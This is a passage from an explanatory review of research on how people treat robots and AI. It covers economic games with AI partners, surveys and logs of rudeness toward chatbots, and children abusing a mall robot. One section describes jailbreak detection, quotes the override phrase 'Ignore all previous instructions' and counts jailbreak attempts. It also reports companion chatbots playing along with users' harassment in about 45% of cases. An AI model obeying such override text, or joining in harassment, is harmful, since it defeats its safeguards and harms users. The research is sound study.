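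If the same applies to robots, fewer people would spare one in reality than say they would. The experiment also shows why inaction is a poor measure of concern for the individual. The students who let the timer run out probably objected to redirecting the shock or couldn't decide in time. They presumably didn't care more about the single mouse than about the other five.

The comparison between individuals is harder to interpret. Students who favored sacrificing one to save many in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button for the imaginary mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relation). The relation was weaker and not statistically significant for the live mice (odds ratio 1.35, p = .406). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical answers did not predict the real decision.

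The data don't establish this. The 95% interval for the live mice, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the odds ratio for the imaginary mice. The two relations do not differ significantly. Bostyn and colleagues' Bayesian analysis favored no relation by 5.6 to 1, but it compared this with an alternative that allowed for extremely strong relations, so a modest one remains possible. Evans (2019) discussed the question in a commentary, and Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) replied. In another commentary, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that they had made such comparisons earlier.

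Hypothetical answers did predict how students felt about the decision. Those who favored saving the greater number had fewer doubts about what they did with the live mice and felt less uncomfortable. Students with more empathy for mice felt more uncomfortable (r = .25), but the study found no relation between their empathy and what they decided. We would expect this if empathy doesn't clearly favor either choice, since someone who hates to see mice suffer has reason both to protect the five and to avoid hurting the one.

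Unlike the mouse experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, a robot dilemma sets sympathy for the robot against sympathy for the humans. The mice could also feel a shock, while many people doubt that a robot can feel anything. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often people would sacrifice a robot, but it does give us a reason to test such choices when something is at stake.

De Freitas and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Afterward, people who had watched the first video rated their belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds at 6.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.0 for those who had watched the second. The first group also said they would be more comfortable around robot staff. All participants then chose which of two organizations would receive a real dollar. Half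 of the first group chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, compared with 40% of the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had described the society as promoting humanlike robots, so even a clear difference might have reflected enthusiasm for technology more than moral concern.

### Soldiers and their bomb-disposal robots

In real life, bomb-disposal teams risk robots instead of people by sending the robots to approach explosives. The researcher Julie Carpenter interviewed people who do this work and found that some had grown attached to their robots but still sent them into danger.

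Schömbs and colleagues quote one of them, Brady, whose team named its TALON robot Elly. He coaxed Elly with "C'mon honey" while operating it, and described such robots as almost part of the family. These robots don't look human and can't plead, so their appearance is unlikely to explain the attachment. Working with one every day, when lives depend on it, may matter more than how it looks.

Brady became fond of a robot he used for dangerous work, whereas participants in the study by De Freitas and colleagues cared less about imaginary mining robots after learning that the robots did dangerous work. But being fond of a robot is different from believing that it can be wronged. People also name boats and talk to old cars, and may be sad to lose them. A soldier who thinks of Elly in this way can send it toward a bomb without acting against their beliefs.

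Even a soldier who believes the robot matters has a strong reason to send it, since the alternative may be to send a colleague. Soldiers also follow orders and procedures, so the decision is not entirely theirs. Their conduct shows that soldiers can be attached to a robot and still put it at risk, but it can't show how much they would give up for the robot if they were free to choose.

RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?* says some soldiers have "reportedly risked their lives" to save the robots they work with. Schömbs and colleagues describe the evidence that empathy for a robot affects soldiers' decisions as anecdotal. A soldier might also recover a damaged robot because the team needs it for the next bomb. *Caring About Robots* nevertheless advises against painting a cute face on a bomb-retrieving robot. The risk may be small, but a soldier who hesitates to send the robot could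 end up having to retrieve the bomb in person.

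## Exploiting an AI partner in games played for money

In sacrificial dilemmas, participants can spare an imaginary robot at no cost to themselves. Economic games put a price on being considerate, because participants take home real money that depends on their own choice and a partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best known of these games, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect (act selfishly). Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used these payoffs, with each point worth two cents:

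| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 70, partner 70 | You 0, partner 100 |
| **You defect** | You 100, partner 0 | You 30, partner 30 |

You earn 30 points more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 30 points instead of the 70 they would get if both cooperated.

A game like this tests conduct better than a questionnaire does, because people can't appear kind without giving up or risking money. It also concerns a specific act toward a specific partner. But the choice alone doesn't reveal the motive. Someone may defect out of greed, or because they expect the partner to defect and don't want to end up with nothing. So researchers also ask players what they expect the partner to do. A player who defects while expecting the partner to cooperate is exploiting the partner.

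### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through the online labor market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played one game once, against either another participant or an AI, and knew which. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players get nothing if both defect. In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each, while a defector always gets 50. Karpus and colleagues designed the last game in the table, reciprocity. By its final decision, one player has just taken a risk for the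 other with nothing extra to gain. The other player can then take $2 and leave their partner nothing, or take $1 and leave their partner $1.

| Game and player | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
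| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | not asked | not asked | 43% | 22% |

The clearest evidence comes from the second player in the trust game, who already knows that the partner has cooperated, so fear of being cheated can't explain defection. Three quarters of second players cooperated in return when their partner was human, but only a third did when it was an AI.

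The stag hunt helps rule out another explanation, that people simply want to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than they would have by cooperating. People cooperated with the AI about as often as with a human. Across the games, though, they were somewhat more likely to explain their cooperation by their own interests when the partner was an AI, and by mutual benefit when the partner was human.

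Karpus and colleagues conclude that people trust AI partners as much as human ones but are more willing to exploit them. The prisoner's dilemma results support this less strongly than the trust game results. Of the 100 people with a human partner, 17 defected while expecting cooperation, compared with 24 of the 101 with an AI partner. That gap accounts for only about half of the 13-point difference in cooperation, and the rest comes from people who defected and expected the AI to defect too. The difference in cooperation was significant in a one-tailed test (p = .028) but would not have been in a two-tailed test (p of about .055).

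After each game, participants rated how guilty they felt. In the reciprocity game, people who had exploited a kind AI felt significantly less guilty than those who had exploited a kind human. Guilt is the closest thing to moral concern that Karpus and colleagues measured. They did not ask participants whether it matters how people treat an AI, so the games can't show whether anyone acted against their own stated view.

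### A comparison with Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 of the earlier American participants. In the trust game, 56% of the Japanese second players returned an AI's cooperation and 66% returned a human's. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% cooperated with an AI and 41% with a human.

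The data can't establish the researchers' claim that algorithm exploitation is "absent in Japan," because by their own calculation the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed. They have better evidence that the effect is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game. The difference between the countries was significant in that game (p = .006) but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

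The two groups also played in different years, the Americans in 2019 and the Japanese in the summer of 2021. Karpus and colleagues found more cooperation when they repeated the game of chicken with Americans in 2020, and suggested that the pandemic might have made people more cooperative. The pandemic could have affected the Japanese participants too.

Guilt differed more clearly. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants. Americans who had exploited a human averaged only 1.5. These ratings come only from people who exploited their partner, so they leave out those who may have cooperated because they expected to feel very guilty. The Japanese participants may have felt worse because they credited the AI with feelings, or because they were more inclined to imagine a person who would benefit from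 its winnings. Karpus and colleagues mention both possibilities but tested neither.

### Similar cooperation with different motives

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found a much smaller difference in cooperation. Their 402 British participants each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs and a new partner every time. In eight of the rounds, a label described the partner as a human or a bot and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants read that the bots had chosen these identities after their training. In fact, the partners were not real, and a computer picked all their moves at random.

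People cooperated with supposed humans 52% of the time and with bots 49% of the time, which was not a significant difference (p = .138). But 40.6% of defections against bots came from people who expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 29.5% of defections against humans. As a share of all choices, people defected while expecting cooperation about 14% of the time with humans (48% × 29.5%) and about 21% of the time with bots (51% × 40.6%).

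| Per 100 choices | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 52 | 49 |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 34 | 30 |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 14 | 21 |

People exploited the bots 50% more often than they exploited the humans, a difference of seven choices in 100. Most of this difference doesn't show up in the cooperation rate, because people defected out of distrust less often when playing the bots. The difference in exploitation was about the same in the 2021 prisoner's dilemma.

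People's stated expectations may not be their real motive, though. Someone who has just decided to cheat a human can justify it by claiming that the human was about to cheat them. People may need no such excuse for cheating a bot, in which case some of the difference lies in how they justify defecting. This can't explain the results of the trust game, because second players already knew what their partner had done.

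Bazazi and colleagues conclude that giving an AI a gender can make people more willing to cooperate with it, because earlier studies of genderless AI found a wider gap between cooperation with humans and with bots. But in their own study, the gap was smallest for partners who did not identify with any gender (49.0% cooperation with humans and 48.5% with bots) and largest for female partners (62.2% and 55.0%). Participants may also have doubted that they were meeting so many real people in quick succession, which would have made them treat "humans" and bots more alike.

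The partner's gender label had a larger effect than whether the partner was a human or a bot. People cooperated with female partners 58.6% of the time and with male partners 39.7% of the time, mostly because they didn't trust the males to cooperate. Bazazi and colleagues report that people were most inclined to exploit females, since 48.6% of defections against them came from people expecting cooperation. But people defected against females the least. Out of all choices, people exploited female partners about 20% of the time, non-binary partners 22% and male partners 11%.

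Participants also answered a questionnaire on their attitudes toward AI, and their answers were only weakly related to how they played. The questionnaire included statements such as "I am impressed by what Artificial Intelligence can do," so it did not measure moral concern.

### Groups, conversation and repeated play

Whether people know they are playing with a machine can matter more than how it plays. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with bots.

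In some of the latest experiments, labeling a partner as an AI matters less. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, analyzed 236 people who had played in groups of three humans and one bot. Some groups believed the bot was a fourth human, and others knew it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who gave it.

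People's contributions depended mainly on how much they and the group had contributed in the previous round. The label made no significant difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than five tokens. In a single prisoner's dilemma afterward, they again found no evidence that the label mattered. Nearly a fifth of participants had doubted what they were told about the group, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

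This doesn't contradict the earlier findings on exploitation. A player who keeps their tokens takes from two other humans as well as from the AI, and the AI bears only a third of the loss. Players also saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell whether the AI had been generous. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label might matter again if people could see what the AI contributed.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory and let some of them talk to their partner. Most played against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without conversation, 84% if they chatted with it once before the game, and 85% if they chatted before every round. Participants who chatted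 with a human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI before every round, though this difference was marginally significant and faded in the later games.

All the human pairs could chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have favored a human partner if they couldn't chat. Repetition also gives selfish players a reason to cooperate. GPT-5.2 almost always began by cooperating but retaliated against defection for longer than humans did, so a participant who cared nothing for the AI could still have cooperated to keep earning points. In the one-off games, an exploited AI had no chance to respond. Other incentives may also help, since Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) report that rewards and punishments help people overcome their bias against partners they assume to be machines.

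Other recent work still finds that the opponent's label matters in repeated games. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), Jiang, Yang and colleagues had 30 people play 150 rounds each against the language model GPT-4 Turbo. They introduced it as a human for 50 rounds, as a rule-based program for 50 and as a language model for 50. Participants' beliefs about their opponent significantly affected most measures of cooperation. The sample was small, and participants could not chat with their opponent.

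### Who receives the machine's winnings

People's behavior in these games may not show that they give AI a low moral priority, because an AI can't spend its winnings, so taking them may not wrong anyone. In the trust game, a second player who cooperates with a human gives up 60 cents so that the human gets $1.40. Cooperating with an AI also means giving up 60 cents, but as far as the player knows, no one receives anything.

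Karpus and colleagues suggest another reason for not repaying an AI. When a human cooperates, we assume they were tempted to be selfish and decided against it. People may think a machine only does what it was programmed to do, and so has made no sacrifice that they should repay.

A better test is to vary who gets the AI's money. In a later version of their experiment, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. In the trust game, these participants still exploited the AI more than they exploited a human. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have cared less about an unnamed institution than about a particular person.

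*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, an online experiment by von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis with 1,198 people, included the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give a partner who has no say. Neither fear of the partner nor hope of repayment can influence the decision. People shared most readily with a human, less readily with a machine whose winnings went to a human, and least readily with a machine whose winnings went to nobody.

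The first of these drops came from putting a machine in between, not from a low opinion of the final recipient, who was a human in both cases. The second drop suggests that people give less when no person benefits, which is reasonable whatever they think of machines. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, a summary of the same research, people were almost twice as willing to share when they knew a person would receive the machine's payoff as when they had no information about who would receive it. Without that information, they tended to believe whatever favored keeping the money.

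The older literature is hard to interpret because studies handled a machine's winnings in different ways. Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found drastic differences in what happened to those winnings and what participants learned about it. In the first experiments by Karpus and colleagues, the instructions for playing against an AI said only that the participant's own points would become money.

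The 26 of 77 second players who returned the AI's cooperation are therefore harder to explain than the 51 who did not. They gave up 60 cents, more than the 50-cent fee for taking part, and had passed a test on the payoffs, so confusion is unlikely. Some may have assumed the money would go to a person. Others may have returned a favor out of habit, as the media equation would predict, or wanted to think of themselves as fair. A few may have felt they owed it to the AI.

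A more direct test of concern would ask people to pay to spare an AI something that might be bad for it, such as the permanent deletion of its memory. None of these games offers that choice, since the AI can lose only points. Donations to repair a robot are somewhat closer, but donors may just want a working machine. Participants in a better experiment would first say how much the AI's treatment matters to them, and would know that no other person would gain or lose from their choice. Researchers could then raise the price until each participant refused to pay, and see whether those who had expressed the most concern were willing to pay the most.

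## Insulting and threatening chatbots

Players in the money games had to give up some earnings to treat an AI well, but being polite to a chatbot takes only a few keystrokes, about the same as insulting it. No experimenter tells the user what to type, so obedience can't explain abuse here as it might explain why people hit a robot with a mallet in an experiment. Chat services also store what people write, which lets researchers study behavior outside the laboratory. But these records contain almost nothing about what users believe, and researchers who survey people about their manners toward chatbots don't compare the answers with what the same people typed.

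### What users say about their own manners

In June and July 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries. According to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, 43% said they regularly say "please" or "thank you" to AI tools. KnowTechie adds that 18% always do so and 17% never do. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates had the highest share of regularly polite users, at 55.5%.

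A smaller Japanese survey collected people's reasons for being polite to AI. In May 2026, the news site Mynavi News surveyed 500 of its members aged 20 to 59, about two thirds of whom had used generative AI. Of these users, 34% said they often use polite expressions such as "thank you" with it, and another 32% said they sometimes do. Mynavi News' *生成AIに「ありがとう」は必要?* ("Does generative AI need a 'thank you'?") doesn't give a count for each reason, but says the most common one was that the words come naturally. One man said he feels unsettled if he leaves them out, and a woman said she talks to her television too. Others believed in being polite to both people and machines, thought of the AI as a friend or teammate, or hoped for better answers, and one man said he uses "thank you" to end a conversation that is dragging on.

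Among users who are rarely or never polite, the most common explanation was that AI is only a system. One said he doesn't thank a dictionary or a search engine either. Some didn't want to waste electricity.

None of the polite users quoted in the article says the AI would mind if they were rude. For many people, thanking something they regard as a mere system seems to be a habit that expresses no view about the machine, though it may look as if they are treating it more kindly than their stated beliefs call for. Such a habit fits Nass and Moon's theory of automatic social behavior, but unlike Nass and Moon's participants, these users readily admit to being polite.

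Self-interest can also motivate both politeness and rudeness toward chatbots. A survey by the publisher Future, cited in TechRadar's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, found that 12% of people are polite to AI in case of a robot uprising, though some may have been joking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Dobariya and Kumar in which GPT-4o answered slightly more multiple-choice questions correctly when prompts were blunt or even rude than when they were polite.

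In a survey by Tidio, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, most respondents said they had sworn at a chatbot at least once. Users can be polite and rude in the same conversation, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, so it would be a mistake to divide them into polite and abusive types.

All these people were describing their own behavior, and they may have forgotten how they usually write to a chatbot or wanted to seem considerate. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what people actually typed in 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's website Claude.ai in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model sorted the conversations and the researchers saw only the totals. The model labeled 81.5% of conversations blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential.

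YouGov counted people while Shao and colleagues counted conversations, so the difference between 43% and 5.6% doesn't prove that people exaggerate their manners. A user who thanks Claude after one long task a day and types ten curt questions in between could truthfully claim to thank it regularly. The AI model that labeled the conversations may also have labeled one blunt despite a single "please." Still, the logs provide no evidence that conversations are usually courteous.

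The figure for rudeness is uncertain too. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies. These were fewer than 5% of the total, but may have included some of the most abusive ones. Shao and colleagues also checked the tone labels against human judgment on only ten conversations, which came from another dataset. If rudeness is as rare as they estimate, those ten probably included no rude conversations.

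### Two ways of detecting hostility

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched a larger collection for hostility. The collection contains 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, with about 1.5 million user messages. The conversations took place from April to August 2023 on a demonstration page for the model Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors try out and compare models.

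Zeng and colleagues used two detectors. One, which they built themselves, is a lexicon of search patterns for eight kinds of hostile or manipulative wording: profanity, insults, threats, jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its rules), sexual coercion, aggressive demands, hatred of groups and false claims of authority. The patterns mainly match wording addressed to the assistant. For example, "you're useless, you keep making the same mistake" would match as an insult.

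The other detector was an OpenAI moderation system that had already labeled every message in the collection for toxic content, such as harassment, hate, sex and violence. Zeng and colleagues treated its harassment and hate labels, which we can call the harassment flag, as the nearest equivalent to their lexicon.

The detectors mostly picked out different messages. Only 10% of the messages that matched the lexicon also had the harassment flag, and only 20% of the flagged messages matched the lexicon. Their agreement was 0.12 on a standard measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

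The lexicon and the moderation system disagree because they detect different things. "Ignore all previous instructions" matches the lexicon but contains nothing toxic, so the moderation system doesn't flag it. A user can ask for a racist joke without saying anything hostile to the assistant. The moderation system detects the toxic subject, but it can't distinguish an attack on the assistant from a request to write an attack on someone else. Zeng and colleagues examined a sample of messages that only the harassment flag had caught and found that 8.1% were aimed at the assistant.

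### From 5% of messages to less than 1%

At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages. This figure includes every request for erotic or violent text that the moderation system detected, so it shouldn't be quoted as the rate of abuse. Zeng and colleagues therefore looked at only the messages that matched the lexicon or had the harassment flag, which made up 3.00% of the total.

Many of these were still false alarms. To find out how many, Zeng and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.8 judge samples of them. For a lexicon match to count, the user had to be speaking to the assistant in their own voice, rather than quoting someone, writing fiction or pasting in code. The share of flagged messages that pass such a check is called precision. Multiplying the number of messages in each group by its precision gives the adjusted rate:

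| Detected by | Messages | Precision | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Lexicon and harassment flag | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Harassment flag only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

The total of 13,470 is 0.90% of the 1.5 million messages. Zeng and colleagues call this the rate of mistreatment aimed at the assistant, but they use "mistreatment" broadly. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak may want an unrestricted answer and feel no hostility. Someone who presses a chatbot for explicit sexual content may be rude or friendly.

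Insults and threats make up a small part of the total. Zeng and colleagues say that about half of the genuine cases in the lexicon are coercion or solicitation, but their category figures add up to more. Jailbreaks and sexual coercion alone account for about three quarters of the cases after adjustment. Profanity, insults and threats aimed at the assistant make up about 0.13% of user messages. Much of the rest is copied text. For example, the 6,403 jailbreaks the lexicon found had only 2,199 different wordings.

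The detectors also miss some mistreatment. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If that rate held for the whole collection, mistreatment in the broad sense would be more than ten times as common as 0.90%. However, the 29 messages came from a small part of the data. All four cases involved solicitation, role-play or sexual pressure. None was reported as an insult or threat, but the sample is too small to rule out that the lexicon missed many insults and threats too.

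### Which models, and at what point in the conversation

Users' messages were flagged for harassment in 0.54% of conversations with claude-1, an early Anthropic model, and in 7.21% of those with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the weaker model's answers caused this 13-fold difference by separating each user's opening message, written before the model had replied, from later messages.

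The differences between models were largest in the opening messages, where the highest rate was 36 times the lowest, or 15 times with duplicate texts removed. In messages that followed a reply, the highest rate was less than seven times the lowest. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the kind of user each model attracts, or from what people choose to try on it. We can't separate these two explanations because the data don't show which users picked a model and which were paired with one anonymously.

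The 13-fold difference also doesn't reliably rank the models by how often people abuse them, because it is based on the harassment flag. By the estimates in the table, only about 13% of the messages with that flag were aimed at the assistant. The difference may mostly reflect which models people asked to write hateful text.

Jailbreaks and demands were most common at the start of a conversation. Coercive wording from the lexicon appeared in 1.14% of opening messages and 0.53% of second messages, then rose to 0.74% by the twelfth. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the rate of hostile language (profanity, insults, threats and hate) rose from 0.53% in the second message to 1.25% in the twelfth. Zeng and colleagues conclude that people arrive with prepared jailbreaks but become insulting as their frustration grows.

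The evidence for frustration is weaker than it looks. Most matches in the hostile group are profanity, and only 11.5% of the profanity in the checked sample was aimed at the assistant. An erotic story that gets cruder as it goes on would produce a similar rise.

Users' messages matched the lexicon more often right after an assistant apologized (3.16%) than after other replies (1.66%). The association held in 20 of the 23 models tested. It weakened but did not disappear when Zeng and colleagues accounted for whether the user had already been hostile. In more than half of the genuine apologies they checked, the assistant apologized without answering the question, which would give a user who had asked repeatedly a reason to be annoyed.

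The apology may not cause the annoyance, since assistants also apologize to users who are already complaining. Models that apologized more often overall received less hostility, probably because they were better trained and caused less frustration. An experiment that randomly varied the apologies could settle whether they annoy people.

It's unclear how far these findings apply to people who use chatbots today. Visitors to Chatbot Arena came to test models, and part of the appeal was trying to break them. The models of 2023 also made mistakes that current ones don't. The data contain no user identifiers, so a few people could have written many of the hostile messages. Nobody asked these users whether insulting a chatbot is wrong, so the messages can't show that anyone acted against their own view.

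The 0.90% rate only coincidentally matches the 0.9% of Claude.ai conversations that Shao and colleagues' model labeled rude. The first figure is for messages, most of them jailbreaks and sexual requests, while the second is for conversations with a rude tone.

### Earlier chatbots and AI companions

People abused chatbots long before they could talk to language models. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the research back to a 2008 study by Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam, who analyzed logs of conversations with Jabberwacky, a prize-winning chatbot built for small talk. About a tenth of the word stems in the logs were abusive, and a similar share of the sample was about hard-core sex. Users also tested the chatbot's abilities and repeatedly raised the question of who was human and who was a machine. De Angeli and Brahnam thought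 research on the media equation had neglected this side of people's behavior.

In 2021, Amanda Cercas Curry, Gavin Abercrombie and Verena Rieser published ConvAbuse, a collection of real conversations with three AI systems, including a social chatbot and one designed for practical tasks. Several expert annotators rated how abusive the users' messages were. ConvAbuse contained more sexual aggression than other collections of abusive language, and users directed it at the system's persona. Zeng and colleagues note that early studies often found gendered abuse of chatbots with female personas.

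We can't compare these rates with the Chatbot Arena rate of one insult or threat in 800. De Angeli and Brahnam counted words, including words not aimed at the chatbot, and people talked to Jabberwacky for fun rather than for work.

Merel Keijsers, Christoph Bartneck and Friederike Eyssel studied 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and found that users made more aggressive and more sexual remarks when it behaved in a more humanlike way. They did not vary Cleverbot's behavior experimentally, and they warn against concluding that humanlikeness causes abuse. Cleverbot learned its replies from what earlier users had typed, so insults may have led to more humanlike replies, rather than humanlike replies leading to insults.

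Humanlike features can also encourage kindness. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), 28 participants said they helped a chatbot out of empathy, and all of them had interacted with a version that had at least one humanlike feature. Perhaps such features make people respond to a chatbot more as they would to a person, with both sympathy and aggression.

The largest body of evidence on companion chatbots comes from *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An OpenAI moderation system found extreme harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm in 27% of the conversations.

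This percentage is weak evidence about ordinary use because people post the exchanges they find funny or shocking. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection overrepresents extreme material. Their claim that users "overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue" is also doubtful for harassment. Extreme harassment in the first message of a screenshot came from the user 827 times and from the chatbot 679 times. When it first appeared in the second, third or fourth message, it came from the chatbot more often than from the user. Half of the screenshots showed five messages or fewer, so the conversations may have begun long before the first message shown.

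According to Chu and colleagues, the chatbots played along with about 45% of the harassment and refused or deflected it in less than 10% of cases. These percentages are rough because the language model that sorted the replies agreed with human coders only 61% of the time. When users posted harmful messages from chatbots, other forum members seemed more entertained than alarmed. Humor was the most common theme in their comments, making up more than a quarter of the topics.

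Some of the supposed abuse was probably fiction. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that they have murdered its entire family, and the chatbot replies, "You monster!" This reads like role-play. The moderation system classed the message as violent, but it cannot distinguish a user threatening the chatbot from one speaking as a villain.

### When an insult shows a gap

Eriksson and colleagues' respondents disapproved, on average, of constant rudeness to a voice assistant. If people who share this view insult chatbots anyway, there is a gap between their attitude and their behavior. Whether a particular insult shows this gap depends on what the person thinks and what they were doing when they typed it.

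Frustration is the most likely cause of a real gap. Someone can believe it's wrong to insult a chatbot and still do it when a bad answer makes them lose their temper, just as people say things to their families that they regret. The results on apologies fit this explanation. But a single outburst doesn't necessarily contradict what the person said, because someone can disapprove of insulting an assistant every day and still excuse doing it once.

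Frustration also rarely leads to rudeness. Shao and colleagues found some kind of friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in 49.7% of conversations on Claude.ai. Even if every rude conversation involved friction, more than 98% of the conversations with friction were not rude. In most cases, users corrected the model, supplied what was missing or rephrased their request. Friction alone therefore doesn't explain why a few people turn to insults.

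Many hostile messages to chatbots are play, so they don't imply a gap between users' stated concern and their behavior. When a user writes a story with a chatbot, one character's insult to another doesn't express the user's attitude to the chatbot. This explanation doesn't apply if the user stops the story to insult the chatbot itself, but a screenshot of five messages may not show whether that happened.

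Testing limits is harder to classify. Many jailbreaks come in the opening message and are often copied, so they can't be caused by anger at the model's answers. The user may see the jailbreak as a puzzle or a technical check. People who paste in a jailbreak act against their own attitude if they share the survey respondents' strong objection to forcing an AI past its safety limits. But if they object because of the danger to people, the gap isn't evidence about their concern for the machine.

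De Angeli and Brahnam attributed the abuse of Jabberwacky to disinhibition, a loss of normal restraint. People behind a screen are often anonymous and face no consequences, so they type things they would not say to someone's face. If they would condemn the same words afterward, disinhibition produces a gap between their stated views and their behavior. Chu and colleagues worry that companion chatbots that reward abuse, and forums where users laugh at it, could weaken restraint further.

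Assistants now differ a good deal in how they react to abuse, so researchers could test whether people insult chatbots because nothing happens when they do. Guey and colleagues sent eight assistants scripted messages that began with a harmless request, such as help with code, and escalated over five messages to sustained abuse. After the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange unconditionally in 24 of 48 conversations. Claude Fable 5 never did so, but objected to the user's tone in 47. Grok 4.5 kept helping in 44. If the lack of consequences explains the insults, people should stop sooner with an assistant that objects or leaves than with one that keeps working. The experiment can't show whether they do, because researchers wrote all the insults in advance.

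If someone believes that a chatbot feels nothing, they can insult it without contradicting their moral concern, just as someone who thinks a robot can't suffer can shock it with a clear conscience. Many people seem to believe this about chatbots. Ladak and colleagues' respondents rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. In the 2025 empathy experiment, participants who refused to comfort the chatbot mainly said that it was just a program without genuine emotions.

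Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports a study of 300 Americans in which 67% thought it at least possible that ChatGPT is self-aware or has conscious experiences. This doesn't contradict Ladak and colleagues' ratings, because accepting that possibility takes much less conviction than saying that ChatGPT can feel pain. But it does mean we can't assume that everyone who insults a chatbot is sure it feels nothing.

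The belief also can't fully explain the abuse, because losing a reason to hold back doesn't give someone a reason to be abusive. People who think of AI as a dictionary mostly just don't thank it. Cleverbot's more humanlike behavior also went with more abuse, whereas we would expect less if the main cause were that users see nobody there. Some users may insult a chatbot because it answers like someone who has been insulted. They can enjoy the reaction while believing there is no feeling behind it, much as players enjoy defeating a character in a video game.

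## Mistreating robots in public and stepping in to stop it

People usually insult chatbots in private, but when someone kicks a robot in a shopping mall, bystanders may join in, walk past or step in to stop it. Researchers have studied both the people who mistreat robots in public and those who watch. In these studies, as in the research on insulting chatbots, no experimenter tells participants to do harm.

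### Children who hit a robot in a mall

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), by Dražen Brščić and colleagues, describes how children treated a remotely operated Robovie 2 robot as it patrolled a shopping complex in Osaka, Japan. If someone stood in its way, the robot politely asked them to move, and if they stayed put, it went in the opposite direction. Many children persistently blocked its path, and some insulted, kicked or punched it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that one child called it an idiot eight times, and that a couple of times a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

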